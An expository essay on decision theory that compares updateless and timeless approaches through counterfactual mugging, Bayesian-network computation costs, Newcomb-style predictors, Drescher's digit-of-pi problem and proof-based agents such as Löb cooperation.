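After tails, Guaranteed Payoffs requires the agent to refuse to pay, but reflective consistency requires a rule that pays, so no rule can satisfy both. Recalculating the payoffs will not resolve the conflict, because neither side disputes them.

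The hitchhiker case gives some reason to reject Guaranteed Payoffs, but the traveller who pays gets her life in return. Someone could give up the principle for cases like hers and keep it for mixed-upside ones. To show that an agent should pay in the mugging, an updateless theorist has to explain why the agent should still act on probabilities she has since corrected, even though she gets none of the gain. A comment on Demski's post calls choosing a policy by one's own prior the "trivial solution" to the problem of reflective consistency. This solution succeeds almost by definition, so its success doesn't explain why she should act on the old probabilities.

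A critic can also ask why an updateless agent should maximise expected utility. The usual arguments rely on consistency among many choices, but an updateless agent chooses only once, when she picks a policy, and the acts it prescribes can look inconsistent when considered one at a time. Another commenter on Demski's post offers a possible answer based on Leonard Savage's theorem, a standard foundation for expected utility. Savage defined an act as any function from the state of the world to an outcome, and a policy provides such a function. If the agent's preferences among policies satisfy his axioms, she will rank policies by expected utility. This shows that updateless choice can be coherent, but someone who ranks acts after updating can also satisfy the axioms.

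Alternatively, the two sides may be evaluating different things. MacAskill distinguishes theories that judge acts by their own results from theories that judge acts by whether they follow the best rule. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating the updateless choice as cooperation with one's past self, which would give the same advice without a new theory of rational choice. On this view, whether an agent should pay depends on whether she has reason to honour a commitment she would have made but never did. People who feel bound by such commitments could pay while accepting that refusing would leave them richer.

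Whether an agent should pay is mostly a factual question for its designer. The designer chooses the rule before the coin lands and can estimate how often the agent will meet predictors like Nesov's, how accurate they will be, and whether others will penalise agents who pay. If these estimates favour paying, causal, evidential and timeless designers would all build an agent that pays. But a person who has already seen tails can use the designer's calculation only if she has some reason to use the designer's probabilities instead of her own.

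## What updating on a graph saves in computation

A designer choosing a decision rule in advance also has to consider how much computation it will take. An updateless agent may have to consider what she would do in situations she never meets. A timeless agent conditions on what she has seen and compares only the acts now open to her. She also stores her beliefs in a Bayesian network, which is usually far smaller than a full table of probabilities. An updateless agent can use such a network too, so this second saving does not come from updating, although people often attribute both to it.

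### Fourteen numbers instead of 31

Altair introduces Bayesian networks with an example that has five variables. Arrows run from x₁ to x₂, from x₂ to x₄, and from x₁, x₂ and x₃ to x₅. Without the graph, the probability of a complete assignment of values is a product in which each variable depends on all those before it:

P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × P(x₃ given x₁, x₂) × P(x₄ given x₁, x₂, x₃) × P(x₅ given x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄)

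With the graph, each variable depends only on its parents:

P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × P(x₃) × P(x₄ given x₂) × P(x₅ given x₁, x₂, x₃)

If every variable is binary, the agent needs one probability per variable for each combination of its parents' values, because the probability of the variable's other value is one minus that. A variable with k parents therefore needs 2ᵏ probabilities.

| Variable | Numbers needed without the graph | Numbers needed with it |
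|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| x₃ | 4 | 1 |
| x₄ | 8 | 2 |
| x₅ | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 31 | 14 |

For n binary variables, the full table needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than k parents needs at most n × 2ᵏ. With 30 variables and at most three parents each, that is at most 240 numbers instead of more than a billion.

If the graph is correct, the 14 numbers give every event the same probability as the 31 would. The count is the same whatever the agent has observed, so factoring is not a reason to update.

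### Screening off

Observations allow further savings. In Altair's graph, x₄ is evidence about x₂, and through it about x₁ and x₅. Once the agent knows x₂, however, x₄ gives her no more information about either:

P(x₁ given x₂, x₄) = P(x₁ given x₂)

x₂ "screens off" x₄ from x₁, as it is usually put. If the agent has observed x₂ and cares only about x₅, she can delete x₄ and the half of x₅'s table for the value of x₂ she didn't observe. This leaves one number for x₁, one for x₃ and four for x₅, a total of six instead of 14.

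Observing an effect can also make its causes dependent. In Altair's graph, x₂ and x₃ are independent until the agent observes x₅, their common effect, so his statement that x₅ screens off x₃ from x₂ must be a slip. For example, a burglar or an earthquake might set off an alarm. An earthquake is no evidence about burglars until the alarm rings, but after that, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Someone who has heard the alarm therefore has to consider both together.

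A timeless agent conditions on the starting state of her own computation. This screens off outside influences on her decision, and she then makes no further inferences about them (Yudkowsky 2009, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*). In the gum case, she works out the probability of the gene only once, while an evidential agent has to work it out again for each act.

Cutting the arrows into the decision node also keeps a timeless agent from making a confusing inference that Gary Drescher had raised. Suppose act A₁ is worth 1, A₂ is worth 2, and so on. An agent who has already worked out that A₇ is worth 7 then considers A₆. She knows that she always picks the best act, so she reasons that if she picked A₆, it would have to be worth at least 7, which contradicts what she knows about A₆. A timeless agent avoids the contradiction because, when she sets her decision to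 A₆, she infers nothing about the calculation that would have led to it.

### 256 policies or two acts

Suppose an agent will observe three binary facts and then choose between two acts. She could observe eight combinations, and a policy assigns an act to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 policies. A timeless agent conditions on the combination she actually sees and compares only the two acts. In general, m acts and n possible observations give mⁿ policies, and k binary facts give n = 2ᵏ.

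| Binary facts observed | Possible observations | Policies with two acts | Acts compared after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2 |

These figures apply to an agent who compares whole policies one by one, as UDT1.1 requires if read literally. Dai's original UDT1 compares only two outputs, but it must evaluate each in every candidate universe that the output affects, including those an updating agent would have ruled out.

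A policy-chooser can usually avoid the full search as well. If her payoff in each world depends only on the act her policy prescribes for what she observes there, she can choose the eight acts separately, which takes 8 × 2 = 16 evaluations. She can also wait for her observation and choose an act for it alone. That takes two evaluations and is the same calculation an agent who updates does.

Dai's urn, with its five red and five white balls, shows how much computation updating can save. Before each draw, his program S has seen one of 671 possible sequences of colours. Even if S could state only multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, the number of policies would have 699 digits. *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that S could generate many random functions from sequences to predictions and find one that is close to the best. With 671 entries to get right, this would take far too many tries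 to be practical. But Dai described brute-force search only for simplicity and expected a real program to do something cleverer. Updating is harmless here, so S can divide the number of red balls left by the total number left and ignore every other sequence.

Most problems that involve a predictor fall between these extremes. Suppose an agent could make any of eight observations, and a predictor's response depends on what she would do after three of them but not the other five. She then has to compare 2³ = 8 combinations of acts for the three and two acts for each of the others, making 18 evaluations. The number of evaluations grows exponentially only with the number of observations the predictor links together. In Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor links two observations, a full box and an empty one, so the agent has four policies to compare.

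### What inference on a graph costs

Computing with a small graph can still take a long time. To find the probability of one variable, the agent has to sum over the possible values of the others. In a chain of 30 binary variables, she can do this one variable at a time and never needs a table with more than four entries. In a densely connected network, summing out a variable leaves a table with an entry for every combination of its neighbours' values, which is more than a million entries if it has 20 binary neighbours. Summing out the variables in a good order helps, but in some networks even the best order leads to enormous tables.

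Exact inference is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every network would also solve a large class of logical puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. This is because a network can represent a puzzle with many yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Each unknown becomes a fair coin, and each condition becomes a node with three parents. A chain connects the conditions and ends in a node that is true only if they all hold. This final node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No variable needs more than eight numbers, so the agent can easily write the network down, even though she may be unable to calculate with it.

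Logical nodes add connections to a graph. In Altair's version of the two calculators, a common physical influence has an arrow to each machine's state, and each state has an arrow to that machine's output. If all five variables are binary, nine numbers specify the graph's probabilities. A logical node for the true product needs one number of its own and gives each output a second parent, so the total rises to 14. The new node also closes a loop, from the common influence through one machine to the product and back through the other. Inference is fast on networks without loops, but each new loop can make it slower.

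The graph for the prisoner's dilemma can have many more connections. Altair's timeless agent places a separate node above her opponent's choice for each decision algorithm he might be using. With ten algorithms, a full table for his choice needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers. She can avoid most of these by storing only the probability that he uses each algorithm, or by merging the nine algorithms other than her own into a single node, as Altair does.

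The timeless agent still benefits from these nodes. *Timeless Decision Theory* claims that the theory "compactly represents uncertainty about correlated computational processes". Suppose ten slightly unreliable calculators compute the same product, and the agent records only whether each displays an even or an odd digit in a given position. A full probability table for their displays needs 1,023 numbers. With a logical node, the agent needs 21, one for the product and two for each display.

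### Updating as a shortcut

In 2009, Yudkowsky, Dai and Nesov discussed whether an updateless agent could use these graphs, and how much she could update and still be updateless. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky interpreted the updateless theory as fixed weights on possible universes and a causal graph of each one. Dai doubted that this was his theory, since his program used its "mathematical intuition" instead of causal graphs.

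Yudkowsky replied that he was dividing this intuition into two parts. He could not explain how the first part invents a causal graph, but Pearl's methods already explain how the second recalculates the graph for a given output. He granted that a program able to simulate everything outside itself, particle by particle, might not need a graph. But a real program runs on a computer inside the universe, and the computer's transistors exert a slight gravitational pull on everything else. That pull depends on results the program has not yet computed, so the program would need a simplified model.

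Dai later read one of Pearl's papers and still saw no problem for his approach. When his program considers A₆, it can assume that it returns A₆, predict that similar programs will do the same, calculate the utility, and drop the assumption. He added that when the program sees a similar one choose A₆, it recalculates the expected utility rather than updating. A commenter objected that it does update in effect, because the best strategy would tell it to treat such a choice as evidence that A₆ is best. This disagreement is largely about words. In the urn example, someone watching S predict the next ball could not tell whether it had updated or was following a policy.

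Nesov worried more about the amount of computation. He compared never updating to using a giant lookup table, which lists the right output for every input but is far too large to use. Graphs are useful because they compress such tables, and he thought an agent should update wherever it can. Similarly, in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai described an ideal program as a lookup table that its creator would write with unlimited time, and a real program as one that approximates the entry for the input it has received.

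Nesov also suggested when updating is safe. Suppose an exact copy of an agent leaves on a spaceship. If both receive the same observations, both can update on them and still choose alike, so each can still reason as if she were choosing for the other. If one learns something the other does not know, she cannot use it in a choice that is supposed to determine what the other does. The result of the coin toss in counterfactual mugging is information of this kind.

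This test is useful but is not an algorithm, because to apply it the agent has to know which other processes her choice determines and what information they share with her. Yudkowsky told Nesov that he could probably use a graph without updating it, but that deciding which processes resemble the agent was a logical problem that causal graphs would not solve.

### Programs that learn policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to act. Many such programs keep a running estimate of the average reward for each act, which takes only two numbers when there are two acts. When a predictor responds to the program's policy, relying on these averages can lead the program to earn less reward.

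Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, simulate Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The program takes one box with probability p, and the predictor reads p without seeing which act the program will then pick at random. A perfect predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are then:

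One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 1

Taking both boxes looks better by $1 whatever p is, so a program that compares these estimates takes one box less and less often, until it earns only $1. The policy earns p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 1) = 1 + 9p. This is highest when the program always takes one box, which earns $10. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies programs that learn the values of acts in this way. According to Aryal and colleagues' summary of the results, such programs can settle only on policies that still look best to an agent following them, and may never reach the best policy.

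Aryal and colleagues built a program that compares policies instead. It keeps a finite list of candidate values of p, evaluates each one at every step, and acts on the best. If the predictor has accuracy α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 55%. In simulations the program switched between one box and two at this threshold. But the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it didn't have to learn anything about the problem.

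Their program is based on infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent considers a set of probability models and judges each policy by the model on which it does worst. The theory has an unusual way of updating. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of what her policy would have earned there. Applied to Nesov's game after the coin lands tails, with a single model, this gives:

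Value of paying = 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950

Value of refusing = 0.5 × $0 + $0 = $0

The $5,000 is the recorded contribution of heads, which ordinary conditioning would discard. An agent who compared these values would update and still pay. Aryal and colleagues do not test this problem, and the result depends on a further step in their method, which rescales the values after each update. If the agent rescaled each policy separately, the $5,000 would disappear and she would refuse. To pay, she has to compare both policies on the same scale. She also has to calculate the $5,000, so updating doesn't save her the work of thinking about heads.

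The program runs quickly because the researchers keep its problems small. When it plays a slot machine, it stores only the numbers of plays and wins, since their order does not matter. Its situation also never changes in a way that would call for a different act, so with 11 candidate values of p, it has only 11 policies to evaluate. With eight situations, it would have to evaluate 11⁸, or about 214 million, at every step, unless it could treat some of the situations separately. Aryal and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

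In another of their experiments, the program chose between two slot machines, and in some worlds the better machine occasionally inflicted a loss of 1,000. When only 1% of worlds were dangerous, the program's median shortfall from the best possible play was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary Bayesian program that knew this percentage. When 99% were dangerous but the Bayesian program expected 1%, its shortfall was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the first program. These differences come from preparing for the worst case, so they are not evidence about what is lost by choosing policies.

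### When the saving costs money

Updating saves computation without lowering expected utility when the payoffs can be separated by observation, but it can lower expected utility when a predictor links one observation to another. An agent has to look for such links before she discards the other possibilities, and that search also takes computation.

The value of the search depends on how often it would find a hidden link. Suppose one decision in a million involves a link worth $4,950, the expected gain from paying in Nesov's game. Each check is then worth about half a cent. If a check costs more than that, an agent who takes the cost into account would want a rule that skips it and updates, and she might have no reason to replace timeless decision theory in that environment.

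In counterfactual mugging, an agent can't justify updating first by the computation it saves. The predictor has already told her how her answer on tails affects her payoff on heads, so she doesn't have to search for that link. Her only choice is whether to pay the $100 when asked, so she has two policies to compare, the same as the number of acts. Updating first saves her from evaluating one more branch of the problem, but a rule that does this lowers her expected payoff before the toss by $4,950.

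## When two processes count as the same computation

Every graph so far came with its logical nodes already in place. The timeless answers to Newcomb's problem and the gum case both depend on where these nodes and their arrows go, and Altair concedes that nobody has an algorithm for placing them. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also acknowledges that the theory has no general way to draw a graph for computations that are only loosely correlated, or for one that reasons about another without simulating it exactly, as most real predictors do with people.

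### A predictor with a rough model

Yudkowsky's Andy faced a predictor that copied his whole mind. Suppose a simpler predictor instead writes a small program containing Andy's decision rule, the payoffs and a sketch of his character, but none of his memories. The predictor fills box B if the program returns "one box". Across many people, this method has correctly predicted the choices of 90% of those who took one box and 90% of those who took both.

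Andy must decide whether to draw an arrow in his graph from his logical node to the small program's output. If he draws it, he calculates the usual expected values for 90% accuracy, $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. If he leaves it out, the small program is a separate computation with its own node, so box B is equally likely to be full whichever option he takes, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

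He therefore takes one box if the graph has the arrow and both boxes if it doesn't. He can't tell from the 90% record which graph is right. An arrow from his decision would explain the record, but so would his character, which the predictor sketched and which also influences his choice.

Andy could try to allow for his uncertainty by assigning a probability s that the arrow belongs in the graph. Taking one box is then better by $800,000 × s − $1,000, so he should take one box whenever s is above 1 in 800. The threshold is this low because the prize in Newcomb's problem is so large. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 to 4, a timeless agent cooperates only if the probability of a shared computation is above one half, so doubt about the arrow matters much more. It is also unclear what s is a probability of, since Andy could know every physical fact about himself and the predictor and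 still not know whether to draw the arrow.

The obvious definitions of "the same computation" give bad results. The timeless procedure takes everything the agent has observed as its input, so under a strict definition only an exact copy with the same memories runs her computation, and she would almost never cooperate with a like-minded stranger. Under a loose definition, everyone who maximises expected utility runs it, including causal agents, who will defect against her.

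In *notes on can you control the past*, Nate Soares describes a weaker predictor, Omicron, who cannot work out what someone will draw but can easily work out whether he will take one box. She needs only his procedure for deciding simple problems, which she can run without reproducing the rest of him. Soares suggests that a person can keep the rest of his mind out of the decision by first reducing his situation to a simple, abstract problem. If Andy reasons only from what the small program contains, he and the program go through the same steps, and the arrow seems justified. But he first has to decide to reason that way, and the small program may not include that decision.

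Even exact copies can be hard to recognise. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask how an agent would know that her opponent runs her algorithm if someone had written it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. They also describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Their payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects. Against this opponent:

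EU(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

EU(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

She should cooperate. If he matched her only 70% of the time, she would expect 1.4 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting, so she should defect. Besides finding her own algorithm inside his program, she must therefore include a node in her graph for the random process that sometimes reverses his choice.

### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

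When a timeless agent evaluates an option she will reject, she supposes that a fixed computation has an output it does not have. Philosophers call this a "counterpossible", a supposition about what would follow if something impossible were true. Ordinary logic can't be used to separate reasonable counterpossibles from unreasonable ones, because in it a contradiction implies every statement. Yet some seem reasonable. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It seems right to say that if P = NP were true, the codes that protect internet traffic would fail, and it would still seem right after someone had proved P = NP false.

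The two calculators both compute 678 × 987, which is 669,186. If we suppose that the product were 669,168, both displays would change, but it is unclear what a third machine computing 678 × 986 would show. Its true answer is 668,508, which is 678 less than the original product. To preserve that relation, we would have to suppose that the third machine shows 668,490. We could instead leave its display alone and suppose that 668,508 + 678 equals 669,168. Either choice changes some other piece of arithmetic, and the original graph doesn't specify which piece to change.

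In the garden example, intervening on the sprinkler didn't change the season because the arrow ran from season to sprinkler. Implications between mathematical facts have no such direction. "If A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", so logic alone doesn't determine which fact should change when we suppose the other is different. We have to decide where the arrows go before we can cut them. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a separate obstacle from recognising copies. An agent who had found every algorithm in her environment would still need to know how changing one affects the others, especially those that, like Andy's small program, use an imperfect model of her.

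### Drescher's digit of pi

Yudkowsky had a rule for deciding which computations should change. He told Drescher that computation D depends on computation C if supposing different outputs for C lets the agent infer something new about D's output, given what she already knows. Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) argues that under this rule an agent will act as if she could choose a digit of pi.

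His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is transparent. The predictor picks a huge number i at random and computes whether the i-th digit of pi is zero. It also runs an infallible simulation of what the agent would do if she saw that box B was full. It fills the box if exactly one of two things is true: she would take only box B, or the digit is zero. The agent knows i but cannot calculate the digit, so she gives zero a probability of 10%. She then sees a million dollars in box B and reasons as follows:

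1. The box is full, so exactly one of the two conditions holds.
2. If her computation returns "one box", the simulation returned that too, so the digit is not zero.
3. If her computation returns "both boxes", so did the simulation, and the digit is zero.
4. Each supposition lets her infer the digit, so by Yudkowsky's rule the digit depends on her decision.
5. She must therefore change the digit when she intervenes on her decision node. If she wants it to be zero badly enough, she takes both boxes.

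This is a mistake, since nothing she does can affect pi, and she can make it without having any preference about the digit. If she assumes the digit changes whenever the simulation does, she concludes that exactly one condition always holds and the box stays full. She then compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. Recomputing what she sees usually leads a timeless agent to take one box in the ordinary transparent problem, but it doesn't help here.

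Comparing policies in advance shows what the mistake costs. Suppose that she takes both boxes whenever box B is empty:

| Policy if box B is full | Digit not zero (90%) | Digit zero (10%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

The digit has the same 10% chance of being zero in both rows, so even someone who cares a great deal about it has no reason to prefer the second policy.

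One reader replied that the agent has already seen the million, and that everyone who sees it and takes both boxes finds that the digit is zero, so the agent might as well do the same. Drescher answered that if the agent were going to take both boxes, box B would probably have been empty. Another reader thought the dispute was only about the word "depends". By Yudkowsky's definition, the acidity of water depends on a litmus test, because the test lets us infer it. Drescher replied that the word matters because the timeless procedure changes everything that depends on the decision.

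### How Yudkowsky tried to repair the rule

Yudkowsky accepted that this part of his theory was unfinished and suggested two repairs. One was to build a graph showing which mathematical facts make others true. Drescher asked what would keep such a graph free of cycles. He also pointed out that an agent who had one could use it to check whether taking one box leads to the million, and would not need the rest of the timeless procedure. Dai later raised the same point, since his own theory relies on a general "mathematical intuition" for all such questions.

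Yudkowsky preferred the other repair, which treats facts learned by observation differently from facts learned by mathematical reasoning. The agent knows only from looking at a box that exactly one condition holds. She should therefore draw the box's contents as a physical node with arrows from the simulation and the digit. Intervening on her decision then changes the simulation and the box's contents but not the digit, so she takes one box.

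Drescher doubted that mathematical knowledge can be separated from knowledge gained by observation. If a theorem-proving program reports that a conjecture is true, it is unclear whether its user has learned this by mathematics or by looking at a screen. The predictor could also tell the agent, while her eyes were shut, that it had used the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe to derive that box B contained the million. She would then know the box was full from a mathematical result, without observing the money.

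Yudkowsky admitted that his repair looked ad hoc but thought it solved another problem. Suppose a truthful predictor tells the agent that her opponent in the prisoner's dilemma will make the same choice as she does. The opponent might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If the predictor found the match by simulating her and reading the paper, the match gives her no reason to cooperate. But if she can prove from two programs' code that they return the same answer, without knowing which answer, she should draw the arrow linking them. On this view, whether two processes are linked depends partly on how she learned that they agree. Some readers disagreed, arguing that once she knows the choices match, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain possible, so she should cooperate.

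Another commenter proposed a simpler ban on using physical evidence to infer one mathematical fact from another. A reply described a game in which this costs money. A hidden computation gives a number E from 0 to 2, and the agent also chooses a number C from 0 to 2. If E + C leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, she wins $1, $10 or $100. Before she chooses, a display shows the remainder of E minus her predicted choice. If her policy is to choose the displayed number plus one, going back to 0 after 2, she always wins $100:

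| Hidden number | Display | Her choice | Remainder of the sum | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | $100 |

Under the ban, she can't use the display to learn about E, so she guesses and wins $37 on average. Inferring the hidden fact from the supposed choice made her choose wrongly in Drescher's problem, but here it leads her to the winning act. An agent can get both problems right by comparing whole policies while holding the hidden number fixed, as in the two tables.

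Dai did this for Drescher's problem. He wrote the situation as a program in which the predictor and the agent both call S, and found that S should take one box. But Drescher noticed that someone could instead write the predictor as calling S1, a program with a different name that returns the same answer as S. Supposing a different output for S would then leave S1's output unchanged, and the calculation would recommend taking both boxes. Using one name twice therefore has the same effect as drawing the arrow, so updateless decision theory faces the problem too.

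A reader objected that if two such programs give different answers, the original problem must have been underspecified. Drescher replied that both versions describe the same physical events and differ only about what would have happened if S had returned something else. A decision theory is supposed to tell us what would have happened, so it can't require that information as part of the problem. This seems right, and it also applies to Andy. We can describe every transistor in his predictor without settling whether the arrow belongs there.

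### Searching for proofs instead

If the arrows between computations are so hard to draw, an agent might instead prove what follows from each act. Slepnev's program cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. When the program plays against a copy of itself, this rule looks circular, because each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's.

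A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity. It states that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" about some claim, then it can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. The system can prove from the programs' code that if this claim is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the claim is provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

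Slepnev's program doesn't require anyone to place a logical node. But it checks only whether its opponent will cooperate, not whether the opponent's choice would change if its own did, so unlike a timeless agent, it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

Soares and Fallenstein examine a more general method that corrects this. Their program lists the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a proof that one of its acts would lead to it, and it performs the first act for which it finds a proof. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the best payoff is 3. Against a copy of itself, the program can't prove that either act leads to 3, so it moves on to 2, proves that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it can prove that defecting leads to 3, so it defects.

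The method doesn't require the program to find itself in the environment, because any proof about the effects of its output covers every place where that output matters. In principle, this solves the problem of a copy written in another programming language.

Andy's small program is a harder test. It stops after a modest number of steps, so an agent with unlimited proof search can work through them and prove what the program returns. With the prediction fixed, she can also prove that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one. She takes both, and if the small program is accurate about agents like her, box B is empty. Demski's agent, who could simulate her predictor, lost the million in the same way.

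Soares and Fallenstein also fault the method for needing a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that reveals whether a search will ever end. They can accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical program. The method also fails if no proof exists, which may happen when outcomes involve chance or when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

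They are more troubled by spurious proofs. Suppose we use the method to evaluate another program's choices. The program can choose High, Medium or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but it always chooses Low. We can prove that it doesn't choose Medium. Since a false statement implies anything, we can also prove that if it chose Medium, it would get 3. A search that considers Medium before High would therefore name Medium as the best choice.

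An agent that uses the method on itself avoids this problem. Suppose the system could prove that the agent will not perform some act. It could then also prove that this act leads to the best outcome, so the agent would perform either that act or another one that provably leads to the best outcome. Performing the first would contradict the proof, and performing the other would in fact bring the best outcome. The agent therefore gets the best outcome it can prove is achievable, though the method still gives bad answers about other programs.

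A participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested choosing between competing counterpossibles by trusting the one with the shorter proof. This works well for exact copies, because "If I take both boxes, so does my copy" takes one step to prove, while a spurious proof must first establish what the agent will do. But it doesn't settle Andy's case, because proof length depends on the formal language and on how the programs are written, neither of which should affect whether he takes one box.

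Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either. An agent who is certain she will not perform an act can't condition on performing it, because the act has zero probability. Adding a little uncertainty is not enough, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Suppose an agent would perform the best act only if cosmic rays had damaged her circuits. Conditional on performing it, she would expect to be damaged and in need of expensive repairs, so she might reject it for a reason unrelated to its effects.

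Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a better theory of logical uncertainty would help, but no satisfactory theory existed when they wrote. Logical induction, published in 2016, can estimate how likely a computation is to return a given answer, but it does not determine what else would be different if the answer were different. In later work, including MacDermott and colleagues' mechanised graphs and Aryal and colleagues' 2026 simulations, someone still has to specify how the prediction depends on the agent.

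### Does causal decision theory have the same problem?

Defenders of timeless decision theory can reply that a causal agent also needs someone to draw her graph. Soares and Fallenstein agree that causal decision theory is incomplete here. It treats the agent's act as a single node, but a detailed description of the world contains only transistors or neurons. If she runs on several machines, it may also be unclear where she ends. A graph with one node for her act may leave out something important, such as the risk that she overheats on choices that require more computation.

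The reply is fair but incomplete, because a timeless agent must also distinguish algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out. Experimenters can also test a causal arrow, for example by switching sprinklers on at random and seeing whether it rains less, but they cannot randomise the output of a fixed computation.

The nearest substitute would be to edit Andy's code before the predictor reads it. An engineer could make many versions of Andy that choose differently from the original and see whether the small program's answer changes with them. The result would depend on the edit. Changing how Andy weighs the argument for taking both boxes would probably change the small program's answer too, but if the engineer added a line at the end that swapped his answer, a rough model of him might not reflect it. Someone would still have to say which edit corresponds to supposing that Andy's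 own computation had a different output. Causal theorists could also accept every result, since they already agree that changing Andy's code before the prediction can affect the prediction.

We could answer most of these doubts with a procedure that builds the graph from a description of the world and the agent, with no information about which choice the graph should support. Good tests for it already exist, including a copy in another programming language, the opponent who matches the agent 80% of the time, and Drescher's digit of pi. If two procedures passed all these tests but returned different graphs for Andy's small program, that would suggest there is no fact about whether the arrow belongs there.

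Soares and Fallenstein say it is not clear that a satisfactory general method exists, or even that questions about what would follow from a different output are meaningful. If those questions are not meaningful, timeless decision theory could still give definite advice about exact copies and about genes, where it is easier to agree on the arrows. It would give none to Andy, or to Parfit's traveller when the driver judges her by her face.
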